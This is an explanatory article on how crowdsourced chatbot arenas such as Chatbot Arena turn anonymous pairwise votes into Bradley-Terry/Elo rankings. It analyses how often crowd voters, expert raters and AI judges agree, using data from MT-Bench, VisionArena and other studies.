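# Vote consistency and rater agreement in crowdsourced chatbot arenas

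## How anonymous votes become a chatbot ranking

A chatbot arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by public vote. A visitor types in a question, two unnamed chatbots answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site's operators use many such votes to compute a score for each chatbot and publish a ranking.

The best known of these sites opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research group LMSYS. It became a company in 2025 under the name LMArena and renamed itself Arena in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. The first ranking, published in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), covered nine models and used 4,700 votes after about a week. By January 2024 the site had around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people on some 50 models, according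 to the paper that sets out its methods, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Later that year LMSYS (2024) reported more than 800,000 votes on more than 90 models. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026). In June 2026 the company reported 82 million votes across the whole site and more than 10 million visitors a month.

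AI companies care about the result because a new model's place on the board is public on the day it enters. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, says that every major lab uses the ranking. Labs also use the votes before a ranking is public, by entering unreleased models under codenames. According to Arena's *FAQ*, such a model gets a public score only if its maker decides to release it and it meets Arena's policy. When LMArena (2026) announced a funding round in January, it said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use the site's evaluations to improve their models. Arena sells these evaluations, so part of its income comes from companies whose models it ranks. Those sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Firms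 that buy AI want to know which model suits their own work, as Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reported, and Arena now shows the cost per task next to each score.

### One battle

A battle consists of one prompt, two answers and one vote. Visitors write whatever prompts they like. Chiang and colleagues asked for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because they saw no way to hold many thousands of strangers to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

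After the visitor sends a prompt, the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. Chiang and colleagues weighted the draw toward pairs of similar strength, because a vote adds more information when the outcome is uncertain than when a strong model beats a weak one again. A visitor who cannot decide can keep chatting with the same two models, but few did so for long. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024.

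Then come four buttons. Two of them pick one answer or the other (a decisive vote), and the remaining two read "tie" and "both are bad". Once the visitor has voted, the site reveals the names of the models and draws a new pair for the next prompt, a procedure that Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* still described in November 2026. Votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count. Neither do votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mention a model or its maker, because a visitor can simply ask a chatbot who built it. (Further filters deal with careless and dishonest votes.)

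The voters are self-selected, and Chiang and colleagues expected most to be hobbyists or researchers. English accounted for 77% of the conversations.

### From votes to scores

The share of battles a model wins is a poor measure of its quality, since a model that mostly met weak opponents will look strong. Arena uses a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model gets one number, its Bradley-Terry score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

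```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))
```

A computer uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair of chatbots, so that the pairs the site served most often would not dominate the fit. The 2023 version counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

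Scores in this raw form are small numbers around zero. For display, Arena converts them to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where the same relation reads

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))
```

with A and B now standing for the displayed scores. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 90.9% chance of winning. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and call it "purely cosmetic". (The factor is 400 if the raw scores are in powers of ten. For the formula with e above, it is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, about 174.)

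A model that wins two out of three battles against another has a win rate of 66.7%, or odds of two to one. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, and 400 times 0.301 is about 120, so the two models are about 120 points apart. If the second model also beats a third two times out of three, the first and third models are about 240 points apart. The formula then predicts that the first will beat the third at odds of four to one, or 80% of the time, even if the two have never been matched.

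That last step is an assumption that can fail. Voters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because the three models are good at different things, and a single score per model cannot represent this cycle. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold exactly. They rely on a statistical result showing that the fitted scores still converge to a definite best approximation as votes accumulate, with usable margins of error.

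At first the site computed scores the way chess federations do, adjusting the two ratings after every battle. The adjustment is a constant, K, times the difference between the actual result and the expected one. Under this system, recent battles count more, and the same votes in a different order give different ratings. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the operators switched to fitting all votes at once in December 2023 because a published model mostly stays the same and the full history of votes is available.

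The assumption that a model stays the same soon led to a puzzling result. LMSYS had been pooling two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies a 57% win rate for the older one. Voters may have preferred the March version, but the site had retired it by summer, so the two had faced partly different opponents. LMSYS also considered that the voters or their prompts had changed. It put the March version back online, where it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes, which is some evidence against the idea that only the voters had changed.

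Gaps among leading models have become much smaller. In the first week's ranking, first place led ninth by 311 points, which implies that the top model would beat the ninth 86% of the time. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points. It was 34 points ahead of fifteenth place, which implies a win rate of 55%, and 7 points ahead of second, which implies 51%. Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 5 cents per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated 29 points lower, cost about 1 cent. The more expensive model's answer would win about 54% of the time. When gaps are this small, it matters a good deal how much of each vote is judgment and how much is noise.

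### Intervals and ranks

A score computed from a limited number of votes would differ slightly with another batch of battles, so Arena shows a 95% confidence interval next to each score. If the whole process were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. In 2023, LMSYS estimated the interval by repeatedly resampling its own votes, recomputing the scores and measuring how much they varied. The current software, which LMArena released as open source, computes the interval directly from a formula.

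A score's margin of error depends mainly on the number of votes and shrinks with the square root of that number. On Arena's text leaderboard of 18 November 2026, the first-place model scored 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and the second-place model scored 1522 ± 5 from 20,779. The second-place model had roughly five times as many votes and half the margin.

Unequal vote counts may distort scores as well as widen some of the intervals. In a comparison of rating systems, researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley-Terry scores were accurate only when every model had about the same number of comparisons, and warned that a new model could look stronger than it is. They got the most consistent results from Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. LMArena's software includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with fewer battles fairly, but it is hard to say how well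 this addresses the Michigan researchers' concern without a direct comparison.

Chiang and colleagues set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own, so models share a rank unless the votes clearly separate them. On 18 November 2026, the model with the fourth-highest score had 1507 ± 6, a range from 1501 to 1513. Only the ranges of the top two models, which began at 1516 and 1517 respectively, lay wholly above that. The third model's range began at 1505 and overlapped, so the fourth model gets rank 3. The same rule puts the top three models in joint first place and the next five in joint third.

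Since November 2025, Arena has given each model its own place, based on score alone, and shown a "rank spread" beside it. The older rule gives the best rank in the spread. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds the model's lower limit. The fourth-placed model, for example, had a spread of 3 to 10. The first column alone therefore shows a strict order that the votes do not support.

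Separate 95% intervals for 427 models would miss about 21 of the true scores on average. A statement about the whole ranking therefore needs intervals wide enough to contain every true score at once. Chiang and colleagues reported both kinds of interval.

None of this measures the quality of the votes. The interval covers sampling error, the chance variation in which visitors came, what they asked and which pair they got. Another 10,000 votes will narrow it even if the voters don't read the answers.

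### Why the votes do not reveal agreement

It is hard to tell from nine million votes how often people agree, because almost every battle has a single judge, the person who wrote the prompt. Even if two visitors type the same question, they will usually get different models, and the same model will often word its answer differently the second time.

Very different levels of agreement between voters can produce the same vote log, scores and intervals. Suppose model A has won 600 of 1,000 battles against model B. Everyone might have preferred A's answer on those 600 prompts and B's on the other 400, in which case two people judging the same battle would always agree. Or the public might split 60 to 40 in favor of A on every battle, in which case two people would agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

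The general relation is short. Let p be the share of the public that would choose A's answer in a particular battle, leaving ties aside. Two people drawn at random agree on that battle with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over all battles, this comes to

```
agreement = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2V
```

where m is the average of p and V is its variance, that is, how much p differs from one battle to the next. One vote per battle is enough to estimate m, A's overall win rate. It carries no information about V, for which at least two people must judge some of the same battles.

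So someone has to take battles from the log and show them to new judges. Chiang and colleagues did this with a random selection of 160, asking Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers without knowing which models had written them and to check facts with a search engine. Each battle took three to five minutes. At that pace, one person would need between 8 and 13 hours to judge all 160, which helps explain why such studies cover hundreds of battles and not millions. The new judges are also at a disadvantage because they did not write the prompt. Someone who asked for a toast for a friend's wedding knows the friend, so a stranger might prefer the other toast even if both judged carefully.

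Two raters' agreement rate is the share of battles on which they give the same verdict. Self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same verdict on seeing the same battle again. The log does not help measure self-consistency either, because people rarely see the same battle twice, and the average visitor had cast fewer than three votes by January 2024. Neither agreement nor self-consistency guarantees that a verdict is correct. A visitor who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent, and two such visitors always agree, even when the longer answer is false. Chiang and colleagues found that their experts agreed with each other somewhat more than with the crowd, and attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. They traced the experts' disagreements with each other mostly to prompts that have no right answer.

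## How often expert raters agreed on MT-Bench

The best-known measurement of how often people agree when they judge chatbots comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could stand in for human judges. They concluded that GPT-4 matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. That figure excludes cases in which either judge called a tie. With ties counted, two people agreed about 65% of the time.

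### The raters and their task

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. In one question, the model writes a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, and the smaller Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

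The 58 raters were mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. Questions were assigned at random, so a rater judging a math answer did not necessarily know the math. Each rater judged at least 20 questions and voted after each of the two turns, which produced about 3,000 votes in total.

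Raters were paid $20 for 20 questions, or around $35 an hour, which implies they spent about 34 minutes on 40 votes, less than a minute per vote. The graduate students who later re-judged Chatbot Arena battles took three to five minutes per battle, so haste may explain some of the disagreement on MT-Bench.

Raters also had help that visitors to an arena platform normally don't get, and this probably pushed agreement up. They could skip up to five questions they didn't feel confident about, and they could see a reference solution for some math and reasoning questions. They were also asked to use the tie button sparingly.

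Zheng and colleagues measured the agreement rate between random pairs of raters. If three raters vote A, A and B, they form three pairs, and only one pair agrees, so agreement on that question is one third.

### What happens to the ties

The table gives the agreement rates, with the number of comparisons in parentheses. "Decisive votes only" means that both judges picked a winner.

| Who is compared | Ties counted | Decisive votes only |
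|---|---|---|
| Two raters, first turn | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Two raters, second turn | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |
| GPT-4 and a rater, first turn | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| GPT-4 and a rater, second turn | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) |

Dropping ties removes 242 of the 721 first-turn comparisons between raters, about a third. If each comparison is one pair of verdicts, raters agreed in about 454 of the 721 (63%) and in about 388 of the 479 left after ties are dropped (81%). The removed comparisons therefore included only about 66 in which both raters voted "tie". In the other 176 or so, one rater voted "tie" and the other picked a winner. Because raters agreed in only about 27% of the removed comparisons, dropping them raises the overall agreement rate from 63% to 81%.

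Raters picked opposite winners in only about 91 of the roughly 267 disagreements in the full first-turn data. Those 91 make up 13% of all comparisons. In most disagreements on MT-Bench, one rater picked a winner and the other called a tie. In a ranking system that counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, as Chatbot Arena's did in 2023, changing a win to a tie shifts the result half as far as changing it to a loss.

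About 21% of the votes in these comparisons must have been ties, even though the instructions discouraged them. The researchers also voted on some questions, and they agreed with each other on 69% of comparisons when ties were included and 87% when they were excluded. Those rates come from only 49 and 31 comparisons, so it is hard to say whether the researchers really agreed more often than the recruited raters did.

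### Agreement beyond chance

Two voters choosing at random between A and B agree half the time, but only a third of the time if "tie" is added as an equally likely option. The 81% and 63% agreement rates therefore have different chance baselines and can't be compared directly.

Chance-corrected agreement puts them on one scale, where 0 is what random voting would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual formula for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

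```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

For the first-turn figures this gives

```
decisive votes only:  (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.31 / 0.50 = 0.62
ties counted:         (0.63 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.30 / 0.67 ≈ 0.45
```

The raters got 62% of the way from chance to perfect agreement on decisive votes (a kappa of 0.62), and 45% of the way when ties were included (0.45). The battles left after removing ties are therefore also easier to agree on. If the higher chance baseline were the only reason agreement was 81% without ties and 63% with them, the two kappas would be equal.

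The calculation assumes that random voters press each button equally often. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond correlation* that some measures, such as Randolph's kappa, make this assumption, while others, including Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, take the baseline from the votes people actually cast. The choice makes little difference to the overall MT-Bench figure. If 21% of votes are ties and the rest split evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 0.35 and kappa falls from 0.45 to about 0.43. The choice can matter much more when one verdict dominates. If two raters each choose the same label 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than random.

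That last example is from Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, who reanalyzed the human votes on MT-Bench. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and compares disagreements instead of agreements:

```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

They also treated the verdicts as a scale from A through "tie" to B. If A and B are equally common, a disagreement between a tie and a win counts a quarter as much as one between A and B. On the 761 items with at least two human votes, alpha was 0.478 and raw accuracy was 0.827.

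Chance agreement, which Haldar and Hockenmaier give as the reason for the gap between these two numbers, seems to explain only about half of it. Their accuracy is the rate at which a rater matches the majority vote on an item, not the rate at which two raters agree, and the rater's own vote is part of that majority.

Of the 761 items, 599 had exactly two raters. When two raters agree, both match the majority. When they disagree there is no majority, and Zheng and colleagues count such a split as half a match. Under that rule,

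```
accuracy = (1 + a) / 2
```

where a is the rate at which pairs of raters agree. An accuracy of 0.827 then corresponds to pairwise agreement of about 0.65, which falls neatly between the 63% and 67% in the table. The 2023 study's own majority figures, 81% and 83% with ties counted, fit the formula as well.

The resemblance between 0.827 and the well-known 81% is therefore a coincidence. The 81% excludes ties and compares two raters, while the 0.827 includes ties and compares a rater with a group that includes that rater. Roughly the first 17 points of the drop from 0.827 to 0.478 come from comparing the rater with another rater instead of the majority. The remaining 18 or so come from correcting for chance and giving partial credit for ties.

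Whether an alpha of 0.478 is bad depends on what the votes are for. Haldar and Hockenmaier compare it with 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. But Elangovan and colleagues point out that agreement measures treat all variation as error, as if each item had one correct answer. Some MT-Bench questions have one, but the request for a Hawaii blog post does not. Two raters may disagree about the posts because one read carelessly or because they like different kinds of travel writing, and alpha is equally low in both cases.

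### GPT-4 as one more rater

GPT-4, like other AI judges of the time, tended to favor whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran it twice on each comparison with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 66% of comparisons when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded. The latter rate was slightly higher than the rate at which human raters agreed with each other.

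This does not mean that GPT-4 was the better judge. In the example of three raters who vote A, A and B, the human agreement rate is one third, but a GPT-4 vote for A matches two of the three. Any judge that reliably sides with the majority will score higher on this measure than the people who make up the majority. The 85% also excludes every case in which swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict, because those were counted as ties.

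A fairer test would hold out one human at a time and check whether the AI or that person agrees more closely with the remaining raters, as Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea to datasets where different people judge different items. On MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between text answers, the average alpha of three-person panels was 0.28, and it rose to 0.33 when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the three people. On this dataset, a current model can therefore be at least as good a guide to the preferences people share as one more human.

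Elangovan and colleagues are more skeptical of such comparisons. They argue that machines look as good as people mainly on items where people disagree, because even a random judge can do about as well as a human one on those items. On MT-Bench, they looked at 26 comparisons of Alpaca-13B with GPT-3.5 on which at least three raters were unanimous. GPT-4 matched the raters' verdict on 85% of these, so it missed about one in seven cases that people found clear. The human raters' score of 100% is uninformative, because the comparisons were chosen for unanimity.

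Newer judges have not moved the raw figure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 models on MT-Bench and found that they matched human decisive votes 79% to 85% of the time. The top scores, from models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no higher than what GPT-4 managed in 2023. Yet the same 21 models spread out widely on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. A plausible explanation is that the MT-Bench votes themselves set the ceiling. A judge can't agree with two people who disagree with each other, however capable it is. (The 2026 tests did switch off the models' built-in reasoning where they had it, which may have cost them something.)

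On MT-Bench, the kappas of these models were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues present these low values as the effect of correcting for chance, but ties seem to explain part of the gap here too. Their raw match rate excludes battles that the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Correcting an 85% match rate against a 50% baseline would give a kappa of 0.70, well above 0.51.

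The 2023 study also included a small experiment on how firmly raters held their verdicts. Whenever a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed GPT-4's written reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases. They were willing to change their vote in 34% of the disagreements, and in another 41% they accepted the reasoning but kept their vote.

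Raters changed a third of the disputed votes, and some of those votes were probably mistakes, since a rater who spends under a minute on each vote will miss things. But a fluent argument can also talk people out of a good judgment. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed to show some raters an equally fluent argument for the worse answer, or have them judge again with no argument. The 41% may be more informative. These raters thought the case for the other side was sound and still preferred their own pick, which suggests that many of the disputed battles had no single right verdict.

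### Wide gaps in 2023, narrow gaps now

Agreement on MT-Bench depended heavily on which models were being compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with decisive human votes rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unevenly matched. GPT-4's own verdicts were also more consistent for uneven pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, its verdict stayed the same in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and in 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

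Much of this rise is arithmetic. By the formula in the previous section, two voters agree at a rate of at least 1 − 2m(1 − m), where m is one model's overall win rate. If a model wins 95% of its decisive votes against another, two voters will agree at least 90.5% of the time, even if the prompt doesn't affect how anyone votes. At a win rate of 50%, the minimum is only 50%.

Elangovan and colleagues report human agreement separately for three pairs of models, using comparisons with at least three raters. "Match with majority" is the average share of raters who chose the most common verdict.

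| Pair | Comparisons | Unanimous | Match with majority | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 52 | 50% | 81% | 0.24 |
| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | 36 | 39% | 79% | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 38 | 29% | 74% | 0.26 |

The majority of raters chose GPT-3.5 over Alpaca-13B in 79% of comparisons. This pair had the most unanimous verdicts but also the lowest alpha. Raters largely agreed that GPT-3.5 was the better model, but agreed much less about which of Alpaca's answers were exceptions. The exact values deserve little weight because the samples are small and agreement on the other two pairs doesn't closely match the size of the gap between the models.

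Still, all three alphas are below the 0.478 that Haldar and Hockenmaier found for all models together. Mismatched battles may have raised that pooled figure. Raters can agree on many verdicts in battles like GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B against Claude-v1 because one side is obviously stronger.

Many MT-Bench battles were between models of very different quality. On the benchmark's ten-point scale, GPT-4 graded LLaMA-13B at 2.6, Alpaca-13B at 4.5, Vicuna-13B at 6.4, GPT-3.5 at 7.9 and itself at 9.0. Six models make 15 pairs, and nine of them include LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B. By contrast, the first model on Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026 would beat the fifteenth only 55% of the time, which guarantees only 50.5% agreement between raters. Any agreement above that has to come from people seeing the same differences between individual answers.

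The 81% is therefore a poor guide to battles between today's leading models. The 70% for closely matched pairs is a better one, though it measures agreement between GPT-4 and people. Omar and colleagues report an alpha of 0.28 for human raters on MultiPref, which would mean that two people agree 64% of the time if the two options were equally popular. (For preferences between generated images, videos or speech, they found alphas of only 0.01 to 0.12.) At a rough guess, two careful strangers judging a battle between top models would agree on 60% to 70% of decisive votes, and less often with ties counted.

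The guess could be too low if the leading models have similar scores but different strengths. If one is clearly better at code and the other at prose, people could agree on most battles even though the overall result is close to even. The guess could be too high if the models now write nearly interchangeable answers. Elangovan and colleagues note that when two models perform about equally well, disagreement between raters may be a sign that the outputs are very similar.

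## How crowd votes compare with expert judgments of the same battles

The MT-Bench raters were paid to judge answers to questions that someone else had written. Arena visitors are unpaid, and the vote log doesn't record how carefully they read, so researchers have compared some of their votes with expert judgments of the same battles.

### Chatbot Arena's check of its own votes

For the LMSYS team's 2024 paper, Berkeley graduate students re-judged battles that matched GPT-4-Turbo (OpenAI's leading model at the time) against either Meta's small Llama-2-13B or the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper gives the sample as 160 battles, but its percentages fit 160 for each pairing better than 160 in total. For example, 83.1% is 133 out of 160 but not a whole number out of 80.

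| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, visitor and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, visitor and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

LMSYS concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. It found that experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often than visitors agreed with experts, and blamed most of this gap on visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

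That gap averages two very different results. In the Llama pairing, the experts agreed with each other about 14 points more often than they agreed with visitors. In the GPT-3.5 pairing, the difference was about one point, and visitors matched expert 2 more often than expert 1 did. Some of this contrast may be luck, because an agreement rate near 75% on 160 battles has a margin of error of about 7 points. But if visitors' mistakes explain the gap, it is odd that they made so few in the GPT-3.5 pairing, where the two models were closer. The paper does not report how many disputed battles contained a factual error, which would have tested the explanation directly.

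The paper attributes the experts' disagreements with each other to prompts without a right answer, and it gives two examples. In one, a visitor pasted in a multiple-choice question about the life cycle of plants. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama-2-13B gave the same option with two paragraphs of explanation. A student in a hurry would want the first answer, and a student preparing for an exam might want the second. An expert reading the battle later can't tell which of them wrote the prompt.

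The researchers do not report how they treated ties, which could matter a lot, as it did on MT-Bench. They probably did not discard ties afterward, because nearly all of the 160 battles seem to be included in every published percentage. The human figures are also consistent with every verdict being a win for one side. Most likely, the sample contained only decisive votes and the experts also had to pick a side. The calculations below assume this.

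### What a lopsided pairing hides

A judge who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading anything would agree with expert 1 on 89.4% of battles in the Llama pairing and with expert 2 on 86.9%, because those are the experts' own win rates for GPT-4-Turbo. Visitors agreed with the two experts on 72.8% and 77.8% of battles, respectively. In the GPT-3.5 pairing, such a judge would also agree with the experts more often than the visitors did.

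No visitor could actually vote this way, because the site hides the names, but the comparison shows how much agreement a lopsided pairing produces by itself. Cohen's kappa corrects for this if one works out chance agreement from how often each judge picked GPT-4-Turbo. For the visitors and expert 1 in the Llama pairing, chance agreement is

```
0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746
```

which is slightly more than the 72.8% observed. The full set of figures is as follows.

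| | Llama-2-13B: expected | Observed | Kappa | GPT-3.5-Turbo: expected | Observed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor and expert 1 | 74.6% | 72.8% | −0.07 | 67.1% | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| Visitor and expert 2 | 73.0% | 77.8% | 0.18 | 70.7% | 83.1% | 0.42 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.0% | 89.8% | 0.51 | 75.6% | 79.4% | 0.15 |

Each kappa could easily be off by 0.2 or more with samples this small. Still, the visitor-expert values are low, because visitors and experts often chose the weaker model, Llama-2-13B, in different battles. Visitors chose it in 30 of the 160 battles, and expert 1 chose it in 17. They disagreed in about 43 battles, so expert 1 agreed with only about 2 of the visitors' 30 votes for Llama (30 + 17 − 2 × 2 = 43). Expert 2 chose Llama in 21 battles, and visitors made the same choice in about 8 of them. The two experts both chose it in about 11.

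The votes are still useful for ranking the models, because visitors and experts both preferred GPT-4-Turbo by a wide margin without knowing its name. Kappa does not count this shared preference as agreement. Visitors clicking at random would have given GPT-4-Turbo 50%, not 81.2%. However, the check does not establish that a single vote for the weaker model means much.

The margin was smaller in the crowd's votes than in the experts'. The win rate over Llama-2-13B corresponds to a gap of about 255 Elo points in the crowd's votes and between 330 and 370 in the experts', as one would expect if careless votes pull win rates toward 50%.

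### Estimating how often the crowd is right

Agreement rates can be turned into a rough estimate of accuracy with a few assumptions. Suppose every battle has one better answer, and two experts each find it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

```
agreement = a² + (1 − a)²
```

Setting this to 0.898, the experts' rate in the Llama pairing, gives a ≈ 0.95. (The equation has a second solution, 0.05. Two experts who nearly always picked the worse answer would agree just as often, and only common sense rules this out.)

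If a visitor finds the better answer with probability c, the visitor and an expert agree at a rate of

```
c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − a)
```

Visitors agreed with the two experts 75.3% of the time on average. Solving for c gives

```
c = (0.753 − 0.054) / (0.946 − 0.054) ≈ 0.78
```

On these assumptions, the experts were right about 95% of the time and the crowd about 78%. If the experts are allowed to differ in accuracy, the three agreement rates imply accuracies of 90% for expert 1 and 99% for expert 2, and the crowd's figure stays at 78%.

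For the GPT-3.5 pairing, however, the same equations put the experts at 88% and the visitors at 87%, so the crowd there was about as good as a graduate student with a search engine. Sampling error could account for much of the difference between 78% and 87%. A fair summary for battles of this kind is probably around 80%, with considerable uncertainty in both directions.

The weakest assumption is that every battle has a better answer. For the plant question, it is hard to say what being right would mean. If the experts are instead always right when a better answer exists and split at random when none does, an agreement rate of 89.8% implies that about 20% of the battles had no better answer, and the visitors are right in 82% of the rest. The estimate for the crowd barely changes, but the experts' accuracy rises from 95% to an assumed 100% on a smaller set of battles. The agreement rates alone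 don't show which account is correct. LMSYS's explanation of the experts' disagreements is close to the second.

The model also assumes that visitors err equally often in both directions, which doesn't fully fit the data. If experts are right 95% of the time and visitors 78%, the experts' verdicts imply that visitors should have picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama in about 74% of battles, but they picked it in 81%. Votes for GPT-4-Turbo where an expert preferred Llama made up more of the disagreements than the model predicts. Perhaps GPT-4-Turbo's answers in those battles read well but contained an error that only a search would expose, though the published figures can't confirm that.

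It is also unclear whose verdict should count as right. The experts checked facts more thoroughly, but only the visitor knows what the prompt was for. When the two disagree on a matter of taste, the model counts the disagreement as the visitor's error, which seems backward for a ranking meant to measure what users prefer.

### Checks on other platforms

A later check avoided the lopsided pairings. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Chatbot Arena where visitors upload an image and ask about it. They took five English battles from each pair of models and had four PhD students label them, 516 labels in all. Three experts labeled a subset of 100 battles, so experts can be compared with each other as well as with visitors.

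| | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor and expert | 72% | 56% |
| Expert and expert | 77% | 59% |

The experts agreed less often here than in either of the 2024 text pairings. A broader mix of models would be expected to lower agreement, and the instructions may have lowered it too, since these experts labeled battles by preference. The gap between visitors and experts is 3 to 5 points, well within the sampling error of 100 battles. With the tie-free figures, the simple model gives an accuracy of about 87% for the experts and 80% for the visitors, close to the estimates from text battles.

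Chou and colleagues also computed a Bradley-Terry score for each model from the expert labels alone and compared it with the score from visitors' votes. The Pearson correlation was 0.88, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.87. Both would be 1 if the two sets of scores agreed perfectly. These correlations are better evidence for the ranking than any agreement rate, because they compare the scores that the votes are used to produce. Even if one vote in five is wrong, the models can still end up in nearly the right order if the errors don't favor any model.

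The true correlation may be higher than 0.88. The 516 labels were spread over 17 models, so each model appeared in about 60 labeled battles. This made the expert scores noisy, and noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation. But the models ranged from the strongest commercial systems, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to small open ones. Ranking such a varied group is much easier than ranking today's leading models, whose scores are nearly equal.

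*Search Arena* (2025) reports that three experts relabeled 100 battles between models that search the web before answering. With ties excluded, the experts agreed with the visitor's vote 68% of the time. The task may account for some of the disagreement, because judging such an answer properly means opening its sources, which few people are likely to do for a free chatbot.

*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) describes an arena where models answer with animations of a moving body drawn as dots. Two experts judged 150 battles between OpenAI's o3 and either Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Visitors' votes agreed with the experts' judgments 84% to 89% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 95% and 96% of the time.

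LMSYS's explanation, that visitors overlook facts, can't fully account for the gap between crowds and experts, because the gap also appears with animations. An animation makes no factual claims, and anyone can see whether a figure walks like a person, yet visitors still agreed with experts 6 to 12 points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Inattention probably plays a part, and so might a shared idea among researchers of what a good answer looks like.

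### Surge AI's audit

Staff at Surge AI, which sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. The company's essay blames visitors who skim for two seconds and reward length, bold headings and emojis over accuracy.

The essay gives two examples. In a question about *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer placed one of Dorothy's lines at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other battle, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area (117 square inches, compared with about 64). Both votes look like clear mistakes. However, Surge chose them as emblematic cases out of 500, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such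 mistakes are.

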